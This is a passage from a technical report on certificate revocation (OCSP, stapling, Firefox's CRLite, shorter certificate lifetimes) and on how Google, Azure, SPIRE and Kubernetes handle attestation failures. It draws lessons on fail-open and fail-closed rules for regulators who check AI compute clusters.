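A few issuers serve most popular sites, so one fault could affect many of them. On 25 April, a two-hour failure at the issuer Comodo cut off revocation data for almost 163,000 of the million most popular sites. A hard-fail browser with no stored reply would have refused to open any of them. The failure was visible from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul but not from the other three locations. In August, a five-hour failure at DigiCert, another issuer, affected 77,000 sites and was visible only from Seoul. A responder may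 therefore work for one observer and be down for another, so an operator that reports an outage may be telling the truth even if the regulator can reach the service.

These failure rates are lower than Firefox's partly because the studies measured different things. Firefox counted a reply as missing if it took more than a second, and its users were on home, hotel and mobile networks. Chung and colleagues queried from well-connected data centres. They also examined about 60 hours of logs from Akamai, a company that delivers web content for others, and found no failures among the roughly 20 responders that Akamai's servers contacted.

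Soft-fail probably helped keep the responders unreliable. Sullivan reports that some issuers had outages lasting several days without affecting any site that used their certificates. Since users noticed nothing, issuers had little reason to fix the fault. The longer browsers tolerated missing replies, the more sites a switch to hard-fail would have broken.

### Stapling and the Must-Staple flag

With stapling, the website's server fetches a signed OCSP reply from the issuer in advance and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate. The server cannot forge the reply because it lacks the issuer's signing key. The visitor's browser does not need to contact the issuer, so the page loads faster, the issuer does not learn who is visiting, and a login portal cannot block the check. If replies last a week and the server renews them early, an issuer can be down for several hours without anyone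 noticing. Stapling resembles the passport model of attestation.

Stapling alone does not stop the thief, who can leave out the reply and block the browser's own query. Must-Staple prevents this with a flag that the issuer writes into a certificate at the owner's request. The flag requires browsers to reject the certificate unless a valid OCSP reply comes with it, and the thief cannot remove it without breaking the issuer's signature. A "good" reply saved from before the revocation would still work, but only until it expired. Each site could thus choose hard-fail without browsers having to impose it on the whole web.

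Very few sites used the Must-Staple flag. In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found it on 29,709 of about 113 million valid certificates, or roughly one in 3,800. Among the million most popular sites, they found 100 that used it. They also tested browsers on a site whose certificate carried the flag but whose server had stapling turned off. Firefox refused the connection on desktop computers and Android phones. Chrome, Safari, Edge, Internet Explorer and Opera all accepted the certificate without sending a revocation query of their own, so the flag added no protection for most visitors.

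A site that used the flag could also lock out its own visitors. Chung and colleagues tested Apache and Nginx, two of the most popular web server programs, and found that neither fetched a reply before the first visitor arrived. Apache made that visitor wait. Nginx sent the certificate without a reply, so Firefox would reject it. When the responder was down, Apache discarded its stored reply even if it was still valid, which made connections fail unnecessarily. Nginx kept the stored reply until it expired.

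Sometimes the fault lay with the issuer. Sullivan describes an issuer whose replies lasted only an hour and were replaced about a second before they expired, leaving servers almost no time to fetch the new ones. A Firefox bug report by dveditz, *re-think strictness of OCSP stapling given that other browsers aren't as strict*, describes users losing access to many sites on Microsoft's cloud because the servers stapled incorrect replies and Firefox was strict about them. These users may well blame Firefox, since the same sites open in other browsers.

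Chrome's developers had data to judge how often such failures would happen. In *Feature request*, a discussion about supporting the flag, one of them said that measurements from users showed it was not ready. Another participant, who had never heard of the problem, asked whether those measurements were public. Langley had raised a different problem in 2011. The protocol then let a server staple only one reply, but most sites relied on a chain of several certificates. Stapling more replies would have slowed every connection.

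Reliable stapling was still possible. Cloudflare built a central service that fetched replies well before the old ones expired, retried after failures and copied the results to all its servers. Sullivan reports that Cloudflare then delivered valid replies on more than 99.9 per cent of connections. Chung and colleagues concluded that the responders' outages need not prevent wide use of the flag, because half of the responders issued replies that were valid for a week or more. The larger obstacle was that browsers, web servers and issuers all had to support it, and a site gained little by adopting it early.

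Let's Encrypt had issued 97 per cent of the flagged certificates that Chung and colleagues found. In *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, it announced that it would refuse requests for the flag starting on 7 May 2025, and that very few of its customers used it. By then, browsers were turning to revocation data they could download in advance.

### The Apple outage of 12 November 2020

Apple uses OCSP to check signed programs, the case where Langley thought soft-fail was worthwhile. When someone opens an app on a Mac, a background program called trustd may check with Apple's server whether the developer's certificate has been revoked. Apple can stop newly discovered malware within minutes by revoking the certificate. If the Mac is offline, trustd lets the app open.

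On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, apps on Macs around the world froze or took minutes to open. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) describes a fault that lasted several hours and left many people unable to start the apps they used every day. Some suspected broken hardware or a virus.

The developer Jeff Johnson traced the delays to trustd's connection with Apple's OCSP server, according to *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of reports from that day. He also found that apps opened normally if he blocked the connection or unplugged the Mac from the internet. SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?* explains that the server was still reachable but very slow, so trustd kept waiting for a reply.

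CryptoHack, a website about cryptography, blamed the server's slowdown on the load from millions of people upgrading to Big Sur. Apple said that a configuration error had stopped Macs from storing OCSP replies and that a separate error had affected its content delivery network. Both explanations could be right, because Macs that cannot store replies have to request them more often.

The outage also weakened security after it ended. Many people followed advice to block Apple's server permanently, and CryptoHack expected a lot of them to leave the block in place because nothing appeared to go wrong without the check. SentinelOne advised against blocking because malware was a more immediate danger than the little information the queries revealed.

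Apple promised that within a year it would encrypt the checks, protect them against server failure and let users turn them off. By March 2022, it had introduced new checks that used the standard port for encrypted web traffic, according to *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022), also from The Eclectic Light Company. Blocking these checks caused little delay, so they evidently failed open too. Four years after the outage, OSnews reported that users still could not turn them off.

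### How long to wait for an answer

Failing open did not keep the Macs running, because the rule takes effect only once the software stops waiting for an answer. A fail-open rule therefore needs a time limit that covers the whole check. If the limit covers only the attempt to connect, a server that accepts the connection and then stalls can leave the software waiting indefinitely.

Time limits for revocation checks varied widely between browsers. In Peters's tests, Firefox loaded the page after waiting two seconds for an ordinary certificate or about 12 for an extended-validation certificate. For the latter, the issuer investigates the organisation behind the site more thoroughly. Chrome skipped the check for ordinary certificates but enforced it for extended-validation ones, waiting 30 seconds on Windows or 60 on Linux before showing an error page, even if the site had stapled a valid reply.

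A time limit that is too long can slow a cluster badly. If a job scheduler checks the eight GPUs in a server one after another and waits up to 60 seconds for each, a stalled verifier delays that server by eight minutes even under a fail-open rule. With a two-second limit, the delay is 16 seconds.

If a browser's time limit for revocation checks is too short, it discards answers that would have arrived. When Mozilla's David Keeler tried a one-second limit in a test version of Firefox in 2017, about 90 per cent of OCSP requests were finishing successfully within that time. *Disable OCSP fetching for domain-validated certificates on nightly*, a follow-up report by jcj, found that the shorter limit had made secure connections only 2 per cent faster. The test version then stopped checking ordinary certificates.

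If an attestation service were as slow as those responders and the 100,000-accelerator cluster used a one-second limit, about 10,000 of its checks would time out every hour, even on a normal day. The cluster would leave those accelerators unchecked for that hour under a fail-open rule and refuse them under a fail-closed rule. A regulator would do better to base the limit on measured response times and let the software retry before it treats an answer as missing.

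## How did the web stop needing a live answer about revocation?

Browsers no longer have to choose between soft-fail and hard-fail because they don't need a live query. They now download revocation data in advance, and certificates expire sooner, which leaves a thief less time to use a stolen key.

### The end of OCSP

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the rules for website certificates. In July 2023 it voted to make OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. According to its *Ballot SC063v4* (2023), 28 of 29 issuers and all three participating browser makers voted in favour. An issuer must publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Even if nothing changes, it must publish one at least every four days, or every seven if all its certificates carry an OCSP address. The Forum's background document, *SC-63*, cites loss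 of privacy, frequent incidents at OCSP services and the high cost of running them reliably as reasons for the change.

Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. It had stopped putting OCSP addresses in new certificates more than 90 days earlier, and its certificates last at most 90 days, so every certificate with an address had expired by then. Google's certificate issuer also planned to drop OCSP, but it postponed the removal to 1 May 2026 after some customers asked for more time (Google, *OCSP Support Update*, 2025).

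### Chrome's short list

The full set of revocation lists is too big to send to every browser. According to Mozilla's 2025 announcement of CRLite, its new system for Firefox, there are about 3,000 lists totaling 300 MB, and the only way to keep them current is to download them repeatedly.

Chrome sends its users a selection of revoked certificates, called a CRLSet. According to the *CRLSets* page of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, it is mainly meant to block certificates quickly in an emergency. Google also adds some ordinary revocations from the issuers' lists, through an unpublished process. Chrome does not usually make live checks, although a company can turn them on for its staff.

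By Mozilla's count, a recent CRLSet took up 600 kB and covered about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1 per cent. Since 2024, Google has aimed to include revoked certificates whose issuers report a stolen or exposed key, and to block them within 24 to 48 hours. These revocations matter most, but issuers give no reason for about half of all revocations, and Mozilla suspects that some of those also involve exposed keys.

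### How Firefox fits every revocation into a small file

Firefox's CRLite covers all the revocations in a smaller download. It depends on certificate transparency logs, which are public records of issued certificates. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) explains the current design. Mozilla's server reads the logs to find every unexpired certificate, reads the issuers' lists to find the revoked ones, and builds a file that Firefox uses to tell which certificates are revoked. On 31 October 2024, the server had found 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones.

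The file contains two tables of bits. Firefox checks a certificate in three steps:

1. It hashes the issuer's key together with the certificate's serial number. The hash selects a set of positions in the first table.
2. It combines the bits at those positions into a short result. Mozilla has filled the table so that every revoked certificate gives a result of all zeros. If the result contains a one, the certificate is good and the check ends.
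3. Some good certificates also give all zeros by chance. For any certificate that does, Firefox uses the hash to compute a single bit from the second table, which is zero for a revoked certificate and one for a false alarm.

If the result in the second step is six bits long, about one in 64 good certificates gives six zeros, so roughly 900 million good certificates produce about 14 million false alarms. The first table needs about six bits for each of the 8.7 million revoked certificates, and the second needs one bit for each revoked certificate and each false alarm. Together they take about 75 million bits, or 9.4 MB.

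Mozilla saves more space by treating each issuer separately, because some issuers revoke far more of their certificates than others. An issuer with no revocations takes up almost no room. The file for 31 October was 7.0 MB. An ordinary compressed filter would mark some unrevoked certificates as revoked, but Mozilla has a list of the certificates to be tested, so it can find and correct these errors in advance. Its server can build the file and verify the answer for every known certificate in about five minutes.

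By mid-2024, an earlier version of CRLite downloaded about 26 MB every ten days, which was one reason Mozilla had not turned it on for everyone. The new version downloads about 300 kB a day on average, with a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours in between. Mozilla enabled it for all desktop users from Firefox 137 and announced that Firefox 142 would stop making OCSP queries for ordinary certificates. Schanck's *Enable CRLite on mobile* extended CRLite to Android in Firefox 145.

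A mass revocation could make the file grow just when people need it quickly. Schanck considers an issuer with 180 million certificates that normally revokes one in a thousand, which takes up about 0.29 MB of the file. If the issuer had to revoke all 14 million certificates from one bad week, its share would rise to 10.6 MB. Grouping certificates by expiry date as well as by issuer would avoid most of that increase, because certificates from the same week expire at about the same time.

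### When the filter is missing or out of date

In a test version of Firefox, CRLite handled 93 per cent of revocation checks. In another 5 per cent, its filter did not cover the certificate, often because the certificate was too new. In the remaining 2 per cent, the user had not downloaded a filter.

Firefox used to fall back on OCSP in these cases. Schanck's change for Firefox 101, described in *CRLite filters should expire after 10 days*, made the browser return to live queries if it had received no filter update for ten days. He chose ten days to match the industry's limits on the age of revocation lists and OCSP replies. Mozilla's test code from 2026 still has a step that marks the filter as fresh, so some age limit appears to remain.

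With OCSP disappearing, Firefox now fails open instead. Under default settings, Firefox 147 skips the live query if the filter is missing, is out of date or does not cover the certificate, according to Debian's copy of *NSSCertDBTrustDomain.cpp*. The page then loads unless a stapled or saved OCSP reply shows a problem. According to a comment in the code, this protects the user's privacy at the risk of letting through a revoked certificate.

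Setting Firefox to require OCSP gives less protection than the setting suggests, because a fail-closed rule can fail open when the service it depends on shuts down. If the filter gives no result and the certificate has no OCSP address, as is now true of every Let's Encrypt certificate, Firefox normally accepts the certificate. The programmers call this interpretation of strict checking "confusing, but intended".

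In Mozilla's older code, Firefox stopped consulting the filter once it was more than ten days old, even for certificates that the filter listed as revoked. That made sense while Firefox could fall back on OCSP. But an old filter is less reliable only for the certificates it doesn't list, which may have been revoked after it was built. Issuers rarely reverse a revocation, so without OCSP it would be safer to keep rejecting the certificates that an old filter lists.

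Data can also be incomplete without being old. In a 2025 bug report, a user told Mozilla that Firefox still opened a site whose certificate the issuer had revoked two days earlier because of an exposed key. A fault had stopped Mozilla from reading that issuer's lists. Firefox had no sign that anything was missing, so an age limit would not have helped.

Even so, sending the data in advance defeats the thief in the café. By the time the victim joins the fake network, the browser already has a filter that is normally less than a day old, and blocking traffic cannot remove an entry from it. The thief would have to block the browser's updates from the revocation until the attack, which is feasible for a government that controls a country's network but hard for someone in a café.

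### Letting certificates expire sooner

Shorter lifetimes limit the damage without any revocation data. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47, in stages. No member voted against it, though five issuers abstained. The ballot's main argument on revocation is that it depends on someone noticing the problem, the issuer revoking the certificate, and the browser finding out. Issuers do not always revoke on time, even when the rules require it, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

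According to SSL.com's *Preparing for 47-Day SSL/TLS Certificates*, the maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029. Each limit applies to newly issued certificates, so some of the 398-day certificates issued before the first change will remain valid until April 2027. Let's Encrypt is moving faster than the schedule requires. Its default lifetime is still 90 days, but its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* sets a maximum of 45 days by February 2028.

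Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last just over six days (160 hours). Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that site owners have to request them and that Let's Encrypt does not plan to make them the default. Issuers do not have to revoke certificates this short, because the 2023 ballot exempted lifetimes of up to ten days, falling to seven for certificates issued from 15 March 2026. An OCSP reply could also remain valid for up to ten days, so a thief with a saved "good" reply could already use a revoked certificate for that long. A certificate that expired within ten days was therefore no more dangerous.

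### How long a revoked certificate keeps working

The longest time that a revoked certificate can stay usable depends on two numbers. Let L be the time left until the certificate expires, and let A be the age at which the checker stops accepting its revocation data and refuses the certificate. If an attacker blocks all updates from the moment of revocation, then

longest exposure = min(L, A).

A limits exposure only if the checker refuses to proceed once the data is stale. A browser that loads the page anyway has, in effect, no limit on A, so its exposure is the whole of L. The table gives the worst case, in which the issuer revokes the certificate soon after creating it. The last column assumes that a site renews after two-thirds of the lifetime, which *Ballot SC-081 Input Requested* (Wilson, 2024) describes as fairly common.

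| Certificate lifetime | Exposure if the checker fails open on stale data | Exposure if it refuses once data is 10 days old | Time left at renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days (limit until March 2026) | 398 days | 10 days | 133 days |
| 200 days (limit now) | 200 days | 10 days | 67 days |
| 47 days (limit from March 2029) | 47 days | 10 days | 16 days |
| 160 hours ("six-day") | 6.7 days | 6.7 days | 2.2 days |

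Cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47 reduces the worst-case exposure by 88 per cent for a browser that fails open. It makes no difference for a checker that refuses old data, because the ten-day limit applies first, and only the six-day certificate shortens the exposure further. When updates arrive normally, the exposure is much shorter in every row. The issuer takes up to a day to publish the revocation and Firefox takes about another half-day to fetch it, plus Mozilla's processing time.

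The formula starts at revocation, but a thief may have had the key for months before anyone noticed. Revocation data cannot help during that time, but expiry can if the owner replaces the key at each renewal. A thief who copied one key and has no further access can then no longer use it once its certificate expires, even if nobody discovers the theft.

The same calculation applies to the processor certificates that attestation depends on. AMD's sample certificate is valid for seven years, so a verifier that kept using stale revocation lists could accept a revoked chip for years. Anjuna's default limit on the age of those lists reduces that period to about a day.

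### Expiry as a delayed refusal

Browsers warn users about an expired certificate whether the site's owner forgot to renew it or the issuer was down. Expiry is therefore a fail-closed rule with a delay. If the issuer is down when a site tries to renew, the time left on the current certificate determines how long the outage can last before visitors see warnings.

Suppose an issuer cannot create certificates for three days, and its customers renew after two-thirds of the certificate lifetime, with renewal dates evenly spread. Sites with 47-day certificates would be unaffected, since even those due for renewal when the outage began would have 16 days left. Among sites with six-day certificates, the first would go offline after 53 hours, and more than one in six would be offline by the end of the outage. If the outage lasted 160 hours, all of them would be offline. For a lifetime T and an outage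 of length D, where D is between T/3 and T, the share of sites that go offline is (D − T/3) ÷ (2T/3).

Renewing earlier widens a site's margin without lengthening its exposure. A site that renewed a six-day certificate every day would always have more than five and a half days left, so a three-day outage would do no harm. Earlier renewal does make more work for the issuer. Renewing a six-day certificate after two-thirds of its lifetime means about 82 renewals a year, compared with 365 for daily renewal and fewer than 12 for a 47-day certificate renewed at the same point in its lifetime.

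A website whose certificate issuer is down can also get a certificate from a competitor, because browsers trust many issuers. A regulated cluster would have no such alternative if a regulator ran the only verifier whose results count.

### Chrome's 70-day rule

Chrome has one security check that fails open on purpose after a deadline. Chrome accepts a certificate only if it comes with signed timestamps from certificate transparency logs, which show that the issuer has made the certificate public or promised to. This requirement makes it hard to use a false certificate in secret. A certificate that lasts up to 180 days typically needs timestamps from two logs, and a longer one needs three. To check the timestamps, Chrome needs a current list of the logs that Google recognises.

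Google publishes a newly dated list every day. According to Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a copy of Chrome that has had neither a software update nor a new list for 70 days stops enforcing the requirement. It then accepts certificates without timestamps, as long as they pass its other checks.

Chrome has this deadline because the set of logs changes. A browser with an old list does not recognise new logs, so each month it would reject more valid certificates that relied on them. If Chrome enforced the rule indefinitely, issuers could never safely switch to a new log while old copies of the browser were still in use. With the deadline, they know that after 70 days every copy of Chrome will either recognise the log or have stopped checking. O'Brien (2021), in *Dynamically-updatable CT Log Lists in Chrome*, notes that Chrome treats several other security features the same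 way.

O'Brien also writes that Chrome used to count the 70 days from the date Google built that version of the browser, but now counts from the date inside the list. Mozilla's older code counted from when Firefox stored an update. The date inside the data is better when someone might deliver an old file, because late delivery does not make the file look new.

The deadline does little harm to Chrome's users. Chrome looks for a new list several times a day, so an attacker would have to block every update for 70 days, and a browser that has gone that long without security updates faces more serious risks. A verifier's list of approved firmware also goes stale, and a verifier using an old list rejects sound new versions. But if the verifier stopped checking firmware after 70 days without an update, an operator that wanted to run forbidden firmware would only have to block updates for that long.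 A regulator would do better to keep enforcing the old list and give operators another way to deliver a new one, such as a signed file carried in by hand.

### What carries over to attestation

A regulator can deliver revocation data in advance in almost the same way, and it would not need Mozilla's compression. If it had revoked 1,000 of the 100,000 accelerators in the cluster and identified each by a 32-byte hash, the list would take 32 kB. The verifier could download it every hour and use its last copy when the source was down. Like Mozilla, the regulator would need a full register of the chips to tell a chip in good standing from an unknown one.

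However, a revocation list covers only part of what attestation checks. The domain name in a website certificate seldom changes, but an operator can change a machine's software at any time. The verifier needs new evidence from the machine to detect such a change, so it still cannot check the software during an outage.

Short-lived attestation results help if each renewal requires new evidence. A result that expires after six days limits how long an operator can go without a check, and an operator who cuts the connection can't renew it. If the verifier renewed results without new evidence, a renewal would show only that the connection was working.

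The largest difference is that the operator of a regulated cluster may want the check to fail, while a browser's user wants it to work. The browser fetches updates whenever it can, its clock is usually right, and the attacker is an outsider who has to interfere from the network. The cluster's operator controls the machines, the network and often the clocks. Under Firefox's rule of carrying on with a stale filter, such an operator could reliably switch off revocation checking by blocking the updates and waiting.

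Expiry has the same weakness if the operator enforces it. A website's owner cannot make visitors' browsers accept an expired certificate, but an operator whose own job scheduler checks the dates can rewrite the scheduler or set its clock back. The check has to run somewhere the operator cannot alter, such as a key server the regulator controls or protected hardware in the chip with its own clock.

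## What do cloud operators do with a machine they cannot attest?

Large cloud companies refuse to give work to a machine that fails attestation. They can do this because another machine can usually take the job. Google and Microsoft have also designed their checks so that few remote services need to be running at the time.

### Google's check before each job

A Google server may contain several protected components that take measurements. One might record what started on the main processor, and another what started on a network card with its own processor. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* describes how Google checked them all as of May 2024.

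Google's control software keeps a record of the parts each machine should contain and the software it should run. Whenever either changes, it generates and signs a file, called a policy, for that machine. For each measuring component, the policy lists a unique hardware identity, the correct firmware version, the expected measurements at each stage of start-up and the root certificate for checking signatures. The policy also has a serial number so that Google can revoke it.

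Google runs the check at several points in a machine's life, one of which comes just before the job scheduler sends it work:

1. The scheduler fetches the signed policy from the machine itself.
2. It checks the policy's signature and consults its own copy of the revocation list.
3. It sends a nonce to each measuring component. A management controller on the machine passes the messages along, but it needs no special trust because it cannot forge the components' signatures.
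4. It checks the signed replies and compares the hardware identities, firmware versions and measurements with the policy.
5. If everything matches, the machine receives the job and the credentials that the job needs to reach other services.

Google fails closed when admitting machines. Only a machine that passes attestation gets access to jobs and user data, so one that fails or never replies gets neither. When a machine fails, an alert goes to Google's repair system, which tries to reinstall the machine's software automatically. The machine stays out of use until it passes a new check.

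### Keeping other services out of the check

Google's schedulers have strict availability targets, so Google removed the policy database queries that would otherwise precede every job. A scheduler that relied on them could not assign work while the database was down. The policy is already on the machine, and the public keys for checking it come with the operating system on the verifier's own computer. Revocation lists arrive in advance through the system that distributes revocations for Google's other credentials, which staff can also use for emergency updates.

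When the check runs, only the scheduler, the machine and the network between them have to work. A scheduler outage would stop new jobs even without attestation, so making the scheduler the verifier adds little downtime. The check on an NVIDIA GPU, by contrast, may depend on several services that the operator does not run.

An attacker who controls the machine also controls the policy file stored on it, but cannot alter a signed policy, and deleting it only makes the check fail. The attacker could try to present an old policy that allowed vulnerable firmware, but this works only if the scheduler's revocation list is older than the revocation. The remaining choice between failing open and failing closed is therefore how old a list the scheduler will accept. Google Cloud gives no maximum age. A scheduler that kept using a list for months would fail open on revocation, much as Firefox does when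 its filter is out of date.

Google has a second control that needs no remote verifier when the machine starts. According to Google Cloud, each machine has a credential that it uses to prove its identity to others in the fleet. Google's Titan security chip keeps the credential encrypted and unlocks it only if the machine has started the approved software. A machine that starts a different kernel (the core of the operating system) can't unlock its credential, so it can't join its cluster. After finding a flaw in a kernel, Google issues new credentials that only the patched version can unlock, and revokes the old ones.

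### Most failures come from faulty updates

Google says attestation failures can have malicious causes but that most come from bugs in software rollouts, though it gives no figures. When failures rise during a rollout, Google's systems automatically stop it and alert engineers, who reverse it or release a corrected version.

The automatic stop makes a fail-closed rule much safer. Suppose the operator of the 100,000-accelerator cluster updates its 12,500 servers in batches of 125, and the new firmware doesn't match the expected measurements. If the rollout stops after the first batch, 1 per cent of the cluster is idle. Otherwise, the rule eventually takes every server out of service.

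Google's experience also suggests that a regulator should not treat every failed check as suspected cheating, because if most failures come from bad updates, most of the accusations would be false. The rollout record helps distinguish bad updates from possible cheating. If 125 servers fail in the same way an hour after an update, the update is the likely cause, but a single server whose measurements no update explains deserves an inspection. The record is weaker evidence if the operator writes it, since the operator could time a forbidden change to coincide with a rollout.

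### Azure's local checking service

Microsoft puts a copy of its verifier, the Host Attestation Service, in each cluster of its Azure cloud platform. According to Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation*, the service runs in a locked-down environment alongside other services that control how servers join the fleet. Each server sends it a record of the server's start-up, which a standard security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) makes hard to forge. The service checks, among other things, that the server accepts only trusted start-up software and that debugging tools are off.

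A server that passes attestation receives credentials that it uses to obtain further permissions. The credentials are sealed to the server's identity and measured state. Only that server can unlock them, so an attacker who intercepts them on the network cannot use them on another machine.

Running a copy of the attestation service in each cluster limits how far an outage can spread. If one copy stops, servers in that cluster that have not yet attested must wait for credentials, but other clusters can continue. A broken long-distance link need not interrupt the checks.

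When a server fails attestation, Azure cuts off communication to and from it and opens an incident. Staff look for the cause and for signs of an intrusion. The server can be repaired and request to rejoin only after they finish. Google tries a repair first, which gets machines back sooner. That makes sense if most failures come from bad updates, but reinstalling the software could destroy evidence of tampering. A regulator might ask operators to save the failed attestation evidence and a copy of the disk before any automatic repair.

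### Two Azure products with opposite rules

Microsoft applies different rules to the virtual machines it rents to customers. One type, the confidential virtual machine, must pass attestation before it can start. According to Microsoft, when the machine boots, the processor's report goes to Azure Attestation, a customer-facing service separate from the one that checks Azure's own servers. If the report passes its checks, the service issues a token, and a key store releases the machine's keys in return. The keys decrypt the state of the machine's virtual TPM and unlock its disk.

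Without the token, the disk stays locked and the machine cannot start. As with NVIDIA's key server, this works without anyone having to obey an order to stop. The process repeats at every boot, so an outage affects machines that are starting or restarting, but not running ones.

The other product, Trusted Launch, is designed to catch malware that loads before the operating system. The virtual machine periodically sends measurements to Azure Attestation. If they fail the check, the customer gets an alert through Microsoft's security dashboard, and the machine keeps running until someone decides what to do.

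An outage stops the monitoring of a Trusted Launch machine but not the machine itself. Customers can cause the same gap by accident. Microsoft's *Boot integrity monitoring overview* explains that a customer's firewall rules or proxy can block the connection to Azure Attestation, and describes how to open it. Alerts suit a customer who fears downtime more than a rare infection. A regulator that relied on them would have a record of failed checks but no way to stop the work. It would also need a separate alarm for missing reports.

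Azure Attestation also has a backup. If the service degrades in one region, Azure sends requests to a paired region. Existing connections fail, but customers can retry at the same address to have their machines checked. They cannot create new attestation providers (their own instances of the service, with custom policies) until the first region recovers.

A confidential virtual machine also needs its key store, and the two services may fail together. Google Cloud (2026) reports that in its Oregon region on 20 August 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables cut capacity between data centres and automatic rerouting did not work properly. The incident disrupted key management, access control and virtual machines for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Other regions ran normally, but a backup in the same region might not have helped much.

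### Credentials that outlast an outage

Both clouds have strict admission rules, but a running job also needs a way to continue when the checks stop. Google gives each job short-lived credentials after its machine passes attestation, and requires them for any significant action involving other services on the network. During an outage, a job with valid credentials can continue until they expire.

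Google does not publish how long its credentials last, but SPIRE, an implementation of the open standard SPIFFE for giving software an identity, has published settings. CNCF TAG-Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* names Google's credential system as one of SPIFFE's main inspirations. SPIRE has a central server and an agent on every machine. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the agent first proves the machine's identity to the server. The server then signs identities for the programs on that machine, and the agent stores them until the programs ask for them.

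An identity certificate lasts one hour by default, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and the agent renews it halfway through. To prepare for longer outages, an administrator can set an "availability target" of at least 24 hours, which SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* defines as how much downtime the system should be able to handle. The agent then renews each certificate when its remaining life falls to the target. The certificate has to last at least 12 hours longer than the target, or the agent goes back to renewing at the halfway point.

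| Identity | Lifetime | Renewal | Time left when an outage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, default settings | 1 hour | After 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes |
| Certificate, 24-hour target | 36 hours | After 12 hours | 24 to 36 hours |
| Signed token, default settings | 5 minutes | The server signs tokens as needed | Up to 5 minutes |

With the default settings and evenly spread renewals, no program loses its certificate in the first half-hour of an outage. Half have lost theirs after 45 minutes, and all have after an hour. The 24-hour target prevents any loss for a day, but someone who steals a new certificate can use it for up to 36 hours instead of one. The administrator would also have to extend the life of the server's signing certificate, which is 24 hours by default, because a program's certificate is useless once the signing certificate has expired.

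If the agent itself fails, new programs on that machine cannot establish trust, but existing ones can usually continue until their identities expire, according to *SPIRE High Availability*, documentation from Cofide, which sells a version of SPIRE. After a long outage, an agent's data can also be so old that it no longer recognises the server. By default, the agent won't re-establish trust automatically, so someone has to repair it by hand, possibly on every machine in the fleet.

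Extra servers make such an outage less likely. SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* describes a top tier of servers that authorises a lower tier, which can keep issuing identities while the top tier is down. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) proposes two servers that share no database, keys or hardware. Every machine attests to both, and a small program on the machine sends requests to whichever is working. The program's developers still describe it as not ready for production, although some sites use it. SPIFFE warns that the likely failure with two servers is that one stops and nobody notices for six months.

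These identities prove less than Google's check does. In the two-server design, the TPM identifies the machine but does not show whether its software is sound, so an administrator has to add another tool to measure the software. An operator could therefore change a machine's software and keep renewing its identity, unless each renewal also required fresh measurements.

### When Kubernetes locks itself out

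Operators who build on Kubernetes must choose between its "Fail" and "Ignore" settings themselves. Kubernetes' *secure your admission controllers and webhooks* (2022) explains that Fail, the default, stops an attacker from getting around a control by disabling it. Fail can also disrupt a cluster, so the guidance suggests using it for critical controls and Ignore for less important ones.

Fail can also prevent the repair of the service that caused the problem. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a training exercise based on an outage at the company Jetstack, shows how. When the reviewing service becomes unreachable, perhaps because its machine has restarted, Kubernetes rejects every request the service was supposed to review. If the rule covers the whole cluster, that includes the requests needed to start the service again. These requests stay blocked until an administrator switches the setting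 to Ignore or deletes the rule.

Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes several variations. Two reviewing services may have to approve each other, so if both stop, neither can restart. A service may review the networking software it depends on. In a partial outage, Kubernetes marks programs on failed machines as unavailable so that traffic can go elsewhere, but those updates may also require review. If the reviewing service is overloaded, traffic keeps going to the failed machines.

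The usual remedy is to exempt the reviewing service and core system components from the rule. Anyone who can run software in the exempt area can then bypass the check, so the Kubernetes project also advises restricting access to that area. For simple rules, the project recommends built-in policies over an outside service. This resembles Google's solution, since Kubernetes can evaluate those policies without relying on another service.

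For services that modify requests, Kubernetes recommends using the Ignore setting and then checking the final result separately. If the service is down, requests that already comply still go through, and the later check can stop those that don't. Similarly, an AI cluster could let a service that adds labels or schedules routine measurements fail open, as long as an unattested machine still had to pass a strict check before its first job.

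### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

In June 2025, a fault in Google's Service Control system disrupted the company's cloud around the world. The system checks that each request to Google's APIs is authorised, complies with policy and stays within the customer's quota. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's full report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

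On 29 May, Google added code for new quota checks to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release did not expose the fault. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system, and Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control kept crashing and restarting worldwide.

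Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, increasing intervals between attempts. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases, and recovery in Google's us-central1 region took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's status page was also down, which delayed the first public notice by about an hour.

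Google said the outage did not affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources, according to Pingoru's copy of its updates, *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025). New requests had to go through Service Control, so a customer's virtual machine could keep running while the customer was unable to start another.

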